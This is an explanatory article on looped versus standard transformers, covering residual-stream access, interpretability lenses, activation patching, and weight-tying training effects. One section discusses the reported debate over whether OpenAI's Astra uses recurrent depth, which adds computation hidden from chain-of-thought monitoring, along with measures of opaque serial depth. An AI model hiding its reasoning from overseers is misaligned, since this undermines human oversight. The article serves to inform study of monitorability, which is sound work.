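# Weight sharing and residual-stream access in looped and standard deep transformers

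## What a standard and a looped transformer pass from layer to layer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds a correction to them. The model then uses the result at the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers call such a model untied. A looped transformer has fewer distinct layers and sends each token's list through some or all of them several times before it produces a token.

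In 2018, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, a looped transformer that applied one layer repeatedly and used a small trained function to set the number of repetitions for each token. Later papers also call this idea recurrent depth. A looped transformer reuses its weights across layers while processing the same word, whereas the older recurrent neural network reuses them from one word to the next. By 2026, some large released models used the method. One example in Sebastian Raschka's gallery of language-model architectures is GLM-5.4, which has 78 distinct layers and runs the middle 28 twice.

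Later layers in a standard transformer already have a good deal of access to what earlier layers produced. Looping appeals partly because it is thought to let a model go back over its own earlier work, so we need to compare what each design passes between layers before we can tell what reusing weights adds.

### Inside one layer

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's state. The length of this list is the model's width. The state is also called the residual stream because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. We write h_l for the states of all the tokens as they enter layer l.

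Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's state: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one.

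The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neuron activations, bends them with a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width. The layer adds the output of both parts to the state:

a = h_l + Attention(h_l)

h_{l+1} = a + MLP(a)

or, with both parts folded into one function f_l,

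h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).

Substituting this equation into itself shows what a later layer receives:

h_l = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + … + f_{l−1}(h_{l−1}).

Each layer receives the sum of the original token's embedding and everything earlier layers wrote, but not the separate terms. Earlier attention patterns and neuron activations affect it only through what those layers added to the sum.

Real models also rescale the numbers to keep them in a workable range. They usually rescale only the inputs to attention and the MLP, which leaves the running sum unchanged. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained from scratch in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, also rescales the sum after each addition. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues found this necessary to train the loop at scale. The formula above therefore holds for Huginn only up to a change of scale at every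 step, and early contributions do not keep their original size.

Information also passes from earlier tokens to later ones. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so it stores them in a key–value cache. At layer 10, for example, the new token attends to keys and values that layer 10 computed for earlier tokens. The state therefore carries information up through the layers, while the cache carries it between tokens within the same layer.

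### Running one block several times

In the untied stack the functions f_0, f_1 and so on all differ. To make a loop, take a block of k consecutive layers, call the whole block F, and apply it L times:

h_{r+1} = F(h_r),  r = 0, 1, …, L−1.

Here r counts passes through the block, and h_r is the state at the loop boundary, where one pass ends and the next begins. A common shorthand for this model is (k ⊗ L). Its unrolled depth, the number of layer applications in one forward pass, is k × L plus any layers that run once before or after the loop. The untied model of the same depth is (kL ⊗ 1).

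ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs all of them four times with the same weights, so its unrolled depth is 192. With textbook proportions, a layer of width d has about 12d² weights, with about 4d² in attention and 8d² in the MLP. Ouro's width is 2,048, which gives about 50 million weights per layer and 2.4 billion for all 48. An untied model with 192 such layers would need 9.7 billion.

Each token still goes through 192 layer applications, so the looped model needs about as much arithmetic as the larger model. The cache does not shrink either, because a layer receives a different state on each pass and so computes different keys and values. Ouro's released code stores a separate set for each combination of layer and pass, which Raschka puts at 1.5 MiB per token in total. The developers of Nanbeige 4.2, which runs 22 layers twice, tried sharing one cache between the two passes. According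 to Raschka, this halved the cache but made the model worse.

Because a looped model reuses its weights, it can be compared with an untied model that has either as many weights or as many layer applications. Geiping and colleagues made the first comparison by training a non-looped model with the same number of parameters as the looped model Huginn, on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the non-looped model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, while Huginn, run with 32 passes, solved 9 to 10%. This is good evidence for the value of depth per parameter, but weak evidence about tying itself, since Huginn also did far more computation on each token. Isolating the effect of tying requires holding the unrolled depth fixed.

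Depth-matched comparisons of looped and standard transformers rarely isolate the effect of weight sharing. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares Huginn at 16 passes, an unrolled depth of 68, with Qwen3.6-27B, an untied model with 64 layers. Their depths are similar, but Qwen has almost eight times as many parameters, and a different company trained it on different data.

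### Carry loops and re-read loops

Looped models also differ in what happens to the prompt. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, sort them into two groups. In a carry loop such as Ouro the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and after the first pass it survives only in whatever the state still holds. The equation is the one above, h_{r+1} = F(h_r). In a re-read loop such as Huginn, a few ordinary layers first turn the prompt into an encoded version e, and the loop receives e again at every pass:

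h_{r+1} = F(h_r, e).

Huginn does this by concatenating the state and e, then using a learned matrix to project the double-length vector back to the normal width. The starting state h_0 is random noise. Geiping and colleagues took both choices from earlier work on recurrent networks, where re-supplying the input and starting from noise had stabilized the loop and moved it towards the same end state from any starting state. A fixed point is a state that a further pass leaves unchanged.

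An unrolled carry loop is an ordinary stack of layers, while an unrolled re-read loop also has a connection from the encoded prompt to the start of every copy of the block. Standard transformers lack this connection, so if Huginn retains its prompt better than an untied model does, the improvement may be due entirely to the connection and not to the shared weights.

Olszowiec and colleagues tested both kinds of loop by adding random noise to the state at the entry to the loop. Noise four times as large as the state made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large left the re-read models largely unaffected. The second result is less surprising because a re-read loop already starts from noise and receives the prompt separately.

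The table describes the models for which these papers give full details.

| Model | Loop | Layers in the block | Layers outside it | Passes in training | Outputs supervised in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B | carry | 24 and 48 | none | 4, fixed | the output of every pass |
| Huginn | re-read | 4 | 2 before, 2 after | random, mean 32 | the final output only |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 8 before, 8 after | random, mean 8 | the output after a random number of passes |
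| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 4 before, 4 after | random, mean 16 | the output after a random number of passes |

McLeish and colleagues made Rec-OLMo by converting OLMo-2, a standard pretrained model, into a looped model and training it further. They did the same with Meta's Llama, and several studies discussed later use this retrofitted Llama.

The last column depends on how the models were trained. Developers train a language model by comparing its predictions with the true next token and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Ouro's developers made that comparison after each of the four passes, so the model can produce a word from its state at every loop boundary. Geiping and colleagues made it only at the end of Huginn's computation, and propagated the error back through at most the last eight passes. Ouro and Huginn therefore differ in supervision as well as in block size, number of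 passes and treatment of the prompt, so it is hard to say which of these is responsible when they behave differently.

### One deep network or one repeated program

One correct way to describe a carry loop is as a deeper transformer with repeated weights. Ouro-2.6B, for example, is a 192-layer transformer in which layer 49 has the same weights as layer 1, layer 50 the same as layer 2, and so on. An untied stack of the same width and unrolled depth could compute any function the tied model can, simply by storing four copies of the 48 layers. Any advantage of tying therefore has to come from training, where a constraint can make a good solution easier to find even though it rules out others.

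In the second description, the loop is one program run repeatedly on its own output. This highlights two properties that the first description leaves out. The same parameters act on the state at several depths, so if they can read a piece of information on pass one, they can read it again on pass three, provided it still has the same form. The architecture also doesn't fix the number of passes, so a loop can always make another, while an untied model cannot continue past its last layer.

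Whether another pass helps depends on the model. Huginn's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rises from 49% with four passes to 65% with eight and 70% with 32. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B for six passes instead of the four it was trained with, its accuracy at predicting the next token of mathematics prompts fell from 0.605 to 0.580. They conclude that Ouro had learned a four-step pipeline. Huginn looks more like the repeated program, while Ouro, at least on this test, looks more like the deep network with duplicate layers.

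The choice between these descriptions became a public argument in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked a performance gain in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra to a technique that would leave less of the model's "thinking" visible. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) explained that the technique was recurrent depth. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The extra passes in recurrent depth add computation that never appears in that text.

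OpenAI did not clearly confirm that Astra uses looping. Kahn reported that its researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies some use, but Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted that the company disputed The Information's reporting. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and promised details later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, acknowledged that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's but did not mention looping. An OpenAI researcher, Tomek Korbak, attributed the added difficulty to the model's greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. As of 9 September, Raschka had found no official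 confirmation but thought it highly likely that Astra uses some looping.

Raschka also thought the alarm was overdone, since looping just reuses layers and a model that runs 22 layers twice is much like one with 44. A measure from safety research partly supports him. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers to count the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step, such as a written token. By that count, 32 layers run twice are as opaque as 64 run once. The critics Kahn interviewed were mostly worried about future models. Several did not think looping necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor, but feared that other companies would copy the method and extend it. That worry has some basis, since Huginn's 8 distinct layers already unroll to 132 at 32 passes.

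The number of serial steps is the same whether or not the steps share weights. Researchers can use it to determine how much unseen computation a model has room for, but to find out whether tied weights change what the model does with its earlier states, they have to examine those states.

### Reading and altering a state

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect many states, label each with some property, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the state. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the state contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

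A lens turns a state into words. The logit lens takes a state from the middle of the model and applies the output head, the matrix that normally converts the last state into word scores. This assumes that middle states use the same format as final ones. The tuned lens drops the assumption and trains a correction for each layer, a matrix and an offset, before applying the head. The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes its correction from the model itself. For a source layer v and a later target layer t, it uses the matrix

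J_v = E[∂h_t / ∂h_v],

which records how each number in the later state responds, on average, to a small change in each number of the earlier one. Wang and Reid estimated the average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Multiplying a state by J_v carries it forward to the target, where the output head can read it.

Averaging also weakens the method, because if the response varies a lot between prompts, the differences cancel and the lens returns very little, whatever the state contains. Wang and Reid had this problem with Ouro. A lens aimed at the end of the fourth pass produced only punctuation from the first three passes. Lenses aimed at the end of each pass recovered meaningful content from the second pass onwards, so the first lens had missed content that was present.

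Looped models are also harder to record, because standard recording software attaches to a physical layer and, when that layer runs four times, keeps only the last result without warning. Wang and Reid had to treat each run of each layer as a separate virtual layer before they could measure anything. Reading at the loop boundary, however, is easier than in a standard model. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that every pass ends at the same place in the network as the final pass, so the model's own output layers can decode its result without a separate lens.

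Researchers test whether a state affects the model's answer by changing the state. A lens supplies a unit-length direction d for each word. Adding a multiple of d to the state h, giving h + αd, injects the concept, and subtracting the state's component along d, giving h − (h·d)d, removes it. Activation patching doesn't need a direction. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the state at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and check whether the second answer moves towards the first.

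These tools test different things, and much of the disagreement about looped models comes from confusing those things. Wang and Reid illustrate the differences with a prompt that asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. A model would normally first work out that the country is Italy, which the prompt never names, and then that Italy's currency is the euro.

Information about Italy is present in a state if some procedure can recover it, even one with no equivalent in the model, and a probe is enough to show this. A later component can read the information if its weights respond to the form in which the state holds it. A layer that detects countries along one direction will miss a country stored along another, even if a probe finds it easily. A component uses the information if its output on this prompt depends on it, which only an intervention can show. If the model was using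 Italy, replacing Italy with Japan in the state should change its answer to the yen.

The residual sum doesn't guarantee any of the three for a particular fact, because a later layer can overwrite what an earlier one wrote. Tied weights most directly affect the second. In an untied stack, each layer has its own weights, and training has to fit each layer separately to read what the earlier layers wrote. A loop applies the same layers on every pass, but they can read the information only if it is still in a form they respond to.

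## What later layers can already read in an untied transformer

Each layer of an untied transformer only adds to the residual stream, so what layer 3 writes is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between removes it. Any claim about what looping adds has to account for this.

### Reading from a sum

The final state is the embedding plus everything the layers added to it. The output head multiplies this sum by a matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each term by the matrix and adding the results. Apart from the final rescaling, each layer therefore makes a separate contribution to every word's score.

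Layers inside the model read the state in the same way. Attention and the MLP both start by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, W_in. If we ignore rescaling for the moment, layer l works with

W_in h_l = W_in h_0 + W_in f_0(h_0) + … + W_in f_{l−1}(h_{l−1}).

The layer receives only the total, but its weights determine how much each term contributes to what it reads. Attention and the MLP also end with a matrix, W_out, which maps their internal results back to the width of the state. What layer l reads from an earlier layer j therefore depends on the product of layer j's W_out and layer l's W_in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this product a virtual weight because it acts like a direct connection between the two layers. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

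The number of layers between j and l does not appear in the product. Layer 20 can read layer 3's output as directly as it reads layer 19's, provided its weights respond to the directions in which layer 3 wrote. Different pairs of layers can use different directions to avoid interfering with each other. This is fairly easy for attention because its heads work in parallel, each with its own attention pattern. Each head often writes to only 64 or 128 dimensions of a state with thousands.

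Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. *Talking Heads* (2024) found channels of this kind in two trained language models by tracing a mechanism that suppresses particular items in the context. Earlier layers wrote the relevant features into a small set of directions, and later layers read them. One such channel in GPT-2 had only three dimensions.

Each layer in an untied transformer can read only what earlier layers have written. Layer 3 cannot use layer 20's result, which matters when the model retrieves a fact after the layer that could have used it.

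### Writing, reading and erasing in three dimensions

An example shows what can go wrong between writing and reading. In the earlier riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, suppose the state has width three and the token's embedding is (2, 0, 0).

The first layer identifies the country as Italy and writes (0, 3, 0), so the state becomes (2, 3, 0). The second layer reads with the weights (0, 1, 0), which pick out the middle number, and gets 3. It then writes "euro" as (0, 0, 3), and the state becomes (2, 3, 3). The third layer also reads the middle number but writes its negative, (0, −3, 0), which leaves (2, 0, 3).

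A fourth layer with the same reading weights as the second now gets zero. The vector (2, 0, 3) still contains the euro, but it doesn't show that Italy was ever present. The additive formula still holds because all four terms are in the sum, but two of them cancel.

Trained models may erase information like this because the state has limited space. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the state has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 layers have already contributed 100 neurons for every number in the state, and the remaining 25 layers have just as many neurons reading from it. The researchers found hints of components that clear space: neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and attention heads that look mostly at the current token and write back the negative of what they read. They considered this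 evidence tentative because such a component might delete information only in some situations.

Models also save space by letting features overlap. In the example, each fact has its own axis, so a fourth fact would have to share. Suppose "Rome" uses the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Reading along that direction from (2, 3, 3) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, although no layer has written anything about Rome. Real states have many more dimensions, which reduces this interference. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a model can store many more features than it has dimensions as long as few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. A layer can still read an old write, but it also picks up a little of the other features in the state.

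Normalization weakens old writes in another way. Most current models divide the state by the root mean square of its numbers before a layer reads it. For (2, 3, 0) that is about 2.1, so the Italy reading is 3/2.1, or 1.4. For (2, 3, 3) it is about 2.7, and the reading drops to 1.1. The Italy entry is still 3, but the second layer's addition has made it a smaller part of the state. Dividing every number by the same factor preserves the state's direction, and a later layer can compensate for the smaller reading with larger weights.

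Finally, a layer can move information without deleting it. If the third layer had written (3, −3, 0), the state would be (5, 0, 3), with Italy now on the first axis along with the token's own 2. Reading the middle number would still give zero, even though the information is present. A fourth layer that read the first number could still use it, and training can give the fourth layer of an untied model the weights to do so. Changes of format are therefore less of a problem for an untied model than they could be for a loop.

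### Recomputing the cache from the states

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang et al., 2026) seems to make a much stronger claim about access, arguing that the key–value cache contains no information beyond what is in the residual-stream states. A value is the state entering a layer, rescaled and multiplied by a fixed matrix. A key is computed the same way with a different matrix, then rotated by an amount that depends on the token's position.

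They saved the states entering each layer, recomputed the keys and values from them, and compared the results with the cached ones. In five models with ordinary attention, ranging from 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference was exactly zero. The sixth, Gemma 3-4B, uses sliding-window attention in 29 of its 34 layers, so those layers attend only to recent tokens. Its values also matched, but the keys in those layers did not, because their rotation depends on the position within the window. All six models generated the same 30 tokens whether they used the cache or reprocessed the whole text at each step.

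Qasim and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran SmolLM2-135M on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", then replaced the second prompt's states at one layer with those from the first. Whichever of the 30 layers they patched, the model answered "Canberra", with output probabilities identical to those for the Australian prompt. The same held at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

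The states entering a layer, taken together for all tokens, determine everything the model does afterwards. This follows from the architecture, since the same states and weights must lead to the same computation. The experiment confirms that these models have no hidden second memory, but it doesn't show what later layers have learned to read.

The patching test also does not show that a late state still contains what earlier layers computed. The states at layer 5 determine those at layer 20, but many different states at layer 5 could lead to the same states at layer 20, as in the example where Italy was erased. Even the states at layer 0 pass the test, and they contain only the prompt's tokens, with no intermediate conclusions.

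This distinction affects the paper's reported memory saving. The paper proposes storing one state per token, which takes 5 KB for Gemma 3-4B, instead of 136 KB of keys and values, and recomputing the cache when needed. It counts the recomputation as one rescaling and a matrix multiplication per token at each layer, which is correct only if the state entering that layer is available. Computing layer 20's keys from a state saved at layer 0 requires running all the layers in between again, while saving the state at all 34 layers would take 170 KB, more than the original cache. One state per token is enough to regenerate the later states, but layer 20 can't read them directly from it.

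### How the format changes with depth

The logit lens gives a rough measure of how much the format changes, since it applies the same output head at every depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compares it with the paper's Jacobian lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer "red" to one prompt, the model first had to infer Mars, which the prompt did not mention. Both lenses showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. Below about 58% of the model's depth, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea", while the Jacobian lens still showed the relevant word "color".

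Wang and Reid found a similar gap in Qwen3.6-27B. At layer 36 of 64, the logit lens assigned an average probability of 0.003 to the token that the model went on to produce. The Jacobian lens, which corrects for depth, assigned it 0.019, about six times as much. Both figures are low, partly because the next token may not yet be determined at a middle layer.

The tuned lens, which applies a separate correction at each layer, can predict words even from early layers, but this is weaker evidence of a changing format than it seems. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity matrix. Almost all its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset, which is the same for every input. At those depths, the tuned lens was mostly predicting words that are likely in general, rather than translating an answer that the state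 held in another format.

Even a good correction for each layer mixes changes in how the model represents a concept with the computation that the remaining layers perform on average. The Jacobian lens's matrix includes both. If layers 20 and 40 need different matrices, part of the difference may come from the computation between them. A lens therefore shows that middle states are not in the final format, but it cannot by itself show how much their formats differ from one another.

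### Concepts that stay readable through the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues looked at this more directly by comparing the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to words at different layers. For each layer, they measured how similar every word's direction was to every other's, then compared these similarities across layers. The layers fell into three blocks. In the middle block, which runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, the similarities stay fairly stable.

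The comparison shows that layers in the band organize words in much the same way, but not that they fully share a format. If every direction rotated in the same way between two layers, the table of similarities would not change, but a reader with fixed weights would fail. The directions move towards those of the output head, from almost no similarity at the start of the band to a cosine of about 0.7 twenty percentage points later. But two directions that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can still be at right angles to each other, so it remains unclear how well one layer's readers would work at another.

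There is better evidence that later components respond to these directions. The researchers fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. In the middle band, the MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to word directions as to random ones, but no more strongly to directions written by individual neurons than to random ones. A small group of attention heads also carried word directions from one token to another. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the band that did this most clearly, 67% of the lens readout's top 25 words remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads.

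The model uses this content when one layer's result is the input to a later layer's computation. Removing the strongest word directions at enough layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions.

About 25 word directions are active in the state at once, and they account for at most 10% of its variance. To compare their effect with that of the rest of the state, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part made up of word directions, which carried 6 to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped one sport for another in one of the two parts. Swapping the word-direction part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder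 did so in only 5%.

Later layers can still use the rest of the state. In another experiment, the model was given a passage about the past and had to either predict the next word or identify when the events took place. Its output was consistent with the past tense in both cases, but the word "past" appeared in the lens readout only when the task was to identify the time. During next-word prediction, some later component was reading the tense in another form. So an untied model seems to have a common format for a few concepts at a time, alongside many more specialized connections between particular layers.

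It is less certain that the common format begins a third of the way up. Almost nothing is readable with the Jacobian lens before that, but the lens might be poor at reading states so far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested this without the lens by replacing the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As they adjusted the mixture, the state in early layers changed gradually. From about 38% of the way up, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. Something changes at that depth, but the test does not rule out that earlier layers have a common format of their own.

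The same band appears in Qwen3.6-27B, so it is less likely to be peculiar to Claude. Wang and Reid gave Qwen the prompt "I'm thinking of the largest land animal. What do they eat?" and counted how often its states contained related concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "food" and "tree". They found no instances below layer 20, but 42 between layers 24 and 48 and 37 more from layer 55 upwards. Between layers 24 and 48, they also found 326 instances of words that did appear in the text.

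The count of zero depends on the counting method, which builds each state from up to 25 word directions and ignores any with a small weight. Without that threshold, it finds words at every depth because it always selects something. A simpler count of the top eight words in each readout gives 6 instances below layer 20 and 1,076 in the band. Both counts that screen out weak matches show a large contrast between early and middle layers, though the exact boundary comes from a single prompt.

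Changing the states in Qwen's band changed its answers much as it had in Claude. When Wang and Reid swapped the intermediate concept in a reasoning problem, the answer changed to match in 42% of 192 trials, close to the original study's 40%. Of 36 previously correct answers, 26 stayed correct after they removed the concept the question depended on, and all 36 did after they removed an unrelated word. The later layers were therefore using some of the concepts the lens identified, though in most of these cases the model could still reach the answer another way.

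Content can also remain recoverable across many layers. For the currency riddle, Wang and Reid took a state from the start of Qwen's band and used the lens to carry it 39 layers forward. The result matched the model's next word only 2% of the time, but Italy was still recoverable. Averaging over prompts had cancelled most of the response to that state, but the response to Italy was consistent enough to remain.

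A stricter test for a shared format uses one set of features at every layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a state from a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Tim Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on states from all layers. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

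The same direction can represent the same feature at different depths, so the layers of an untied model share some of their format. But a feature that is active at layer 8 for one token may be gone by layer 12, either because a later layer removed it or because the model then represented the information with different features. In larger models, features stayed active across more layers, and the states at neighbouring layers were more alike.

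### Repeating layers that were never trained to loop

A standard model's own layers can be used to test whether they already share a format. If they do, an early layer should be able to make use of a later layer's output. Earlier studies had found that models often keep most of their accuracy when researchers remove or reorder some layers, which suggests that neighbouring layers can read one another's input. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) went further and repeated blocks of layers without changing the models' weights.

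Lys and colleagues tried simply running a block of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times, for every possible choice of first and last layer. Every version did worse than the original model on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to, and some did little better than guessing. They attribute this to states unlike those the layers received in training. The cause may be a mismatch in format, or the block may have been able to read its own output but repeated the same work, doubling contributions that should have been added once.

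They got better results by averaging. Let s_0 be the state after the block's normal run and s_t the state after its t-th extra run. The state that goes into the next run, or on to the rest of the model, is

ŝ_t = (s_0 + s_1 + … + s_t) / (t + 1),  with s_t = F(ŝ_{t−1}).

After one extra run, half of the state is still the original. The researchers chose which layers to repeat by testing every option on WinoGrande, and the best blocks were 40 to 60% of the way through each model. For Gemma 2 2B, the best block was layers 10 to 13. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after averaged looping, with the stated error in brackets.

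| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 68.8 → 69.5 (±1.3) | 77.4 → 77.4 (±1.2) | 76.2 → 76.6 (±1.2) |
| ARC-Easy | 80.3 → 80.0 (±0.8) | 87.8 → 87.8 (±0.7) | 77.7 → 77.3 (±0.9) |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.8 → 53.4 (±1.5) | 67.8 → 68.1 (±1.4) | 59.7 → 59.6 (±1.4) |
| GSM8K | 25.0 → 26.0 (±1.2) | 68.5 → 68.5 (±1.3) | not reported |
| HellaSwag | 74.5 → 74.7 (±0.4) | 82.4 → 82.5 (±0.4) | 82.1 → 82.3 (±0.4) |
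| MMLU | 53.9 → 54.5 (±3.6) | 72.2 → 72.4 (±3.1) | 34.5 → 34.0 (±3.5) |

Every change in the table is smaller than the stated error, though Lys and colleagues call the gains modest but consistent. The WinoGrande scores also have an advantage because the researchers used that benchmark to choose the layers. They tried two other ways of mixing the states, one of which raised Gemma 2 2B's GSM8K score to 26.4%, the only gain larger than the error. Both versions of a model answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more sensitive. Most of the Gemma scores did improve, but the Llama results are mixed.

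Random noise of the same size as the extra runs' effect generally gave slightly lower scores than looping. The extra runs therefore seem to push the state in a somewhat sensible direction, which would be unlikely if the block could not read its own output at all. Averaged looping lowers scores only slightly, but this is weaker evidence because averaging keeps the state close to its normal value. Together with the failure of plain repetition, these results suggest that the middle layers of an untied model are partly compatible with each other's output, but not enough for looping to be useful without further changes to the model.

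### Converting a standard model into a looped one

McLeish and colleagues showed that further training can supply what is missing when they turned OLMo-2 into Rec-OLMo. A standard model's layers are evidently a workable starting point for a loop. But the additional training changes the layers' weights and repeatedly feeds them their own output, so we cannot determine from the finished model how much of its format was already present in OLMo-2.

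In *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024), Sangmin Bae and colleagues converted standard models too, but let the passes differ slightly. Each pass r uses the weights

W + B_r A_r,

where W is the same on every pass and the thin matrices B_r and A_r belong to pass r alone. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, a correction of rank 8 takes about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. After more training, a version of Gemma 2B with about half its parameters recovered most of the original's performance, and the corrections improved on strict sharing.

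Each correction may partly adapt the shared layers to the format they meet at that depth. It may equally let them do a different job there, since the same small matrices can change both what a layer reads and what it computes. The result puts a rough limit on how different the layers need to be, since a good model can use mostly shared weights with small adjustments at each depth. It does not show that the original Gemma had a common format, because training could have created one once the same weights had to work in several places.

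## Whether tied weights give the state one format at every depth

A looped transformer is less able than an untied one to adapt to changes of format, because the same query, key and MLP input weights read the state on every pass. If one pass stored a fact along one direction and the next pass stored it along another, those weights would have to respond to both. Training should therefore favour a state that the same weights can use on every pass.

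The weights that write to the state are also the same on every pass. An MLP neuron in layer 30 always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so a neuron that responds to Italy on two passes writes in the same direction on both. The virtual weight from layer 30 to layer 5, which links what layer 30 writes to what layer 5 reads on the next pass, is the same from pass one to pass two as from pass three to pass four. An untied model with 192 layers has a separate virtual weight for each of its 18,336 pairs of layers. Ouro-2.6B has the same unrolled depth but only 48 × 48, or 2,304, distinct virtual weights.

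Training connects the passes too. The optimizer adds up the corrections from all the passes and applies the total to the shared weights, which every pass then uses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, work out what this does to the output F. For one layer and R passes, a training step changes F by roughly

ΔF ≈ −η (U_1 + … + U_R)(G_1 + … + G_R).

Here G_r is the correction that pass r would produce if it had its own copy of the layer, U_r measures how strongly the output responds to a change in that copy, and η is the learning rate. With four passes, multiplying out gives 16 terms. Four describe how a pass's correction affects that same pass, as in an untied model. The other twelve describe how a correction computed for one pass affects another. They reinforce the first four if the passes use the layer in compatible ways, and interfere with them otherwise. Li and colleagues designed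 a method to keep training stable even in the worst case, where every term reinforces the others and the step's effect is four times as large. They do not claim that trained models reach this case.

Tied weights don't force the model to use a single format. A layer has thousands of neurons, so some could read the format used in early passes while others read the one used in late passes. Splitting the layer this way would take more capacity than using a common format.

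The idea of a shared format also combines three claims that can come apart:

- One decoder, such as the model's output head, can read the state at every loop boundary.
- Each pass transforms the state in the same way.
- A concept such as Italy keeps the same direction throughout.

Suppose the state has two numbers and each pass rotates it by 90 degrees. If the state initially represents Italy as (1, 0), that becomes (0, 1) after one pass, then (−1, 0), then (0, −1). Every pass does the same thing, but Italy's direction keeps changing, so a decoder that reads along (1, 0) detects it only on every fourth pass. Now suppose the passes compute quite different things, but each ends by writing its prediction of the next word in the output head's format. One decoder then works at the end of every pass, even if Italy has no fixed direction within the passes.

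### How the updates from successive passes add up

Tying affects the state even before training. In *Loop-μP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave random tokens to two kinds of untrained model. One looped a single 12-layer stack 64 times, and the other chained 64 independent 12-layer stacks. The updates that successive stacks added to the state were nearly orthogonal in the untied model but all positively correlated in the looped model.

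A simplified model shows why. Let each step add cWx to the state x, where W is a random matrix and c is a small constant. If the state has not changed much since its starting value U, a loop adds nearly the same vector, cWU, on every pass, so the sum of these vectors after N passes has length proportional to N. An untied model uses a new random matrix at each step, so its vectors point in unrelated directions and the length of their sum grows only as √N. After 64 steps, the sum is 64 times as long as a single step's vector in the loop and 8 times as long in the untied model.

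Multiplying each update by 1/√N keeps the state of a deep untied model at a stable size, but a looped model needs the smaller factor 1/N. With that factor, Wang and colleagues found that the same base learning rate worked best for one, two, four and eight passes, in models with up to 384 layer applications.

This measurement shows that a looped model tends to write similar vectors on each pass at the start of training, because it applies the same function to similar states. Training could easily remove that tendency, since adding the same vector eight times mostly makes it longer. The measurement cannot show that a loop has a common format for concepts, because random weights have not learned any.

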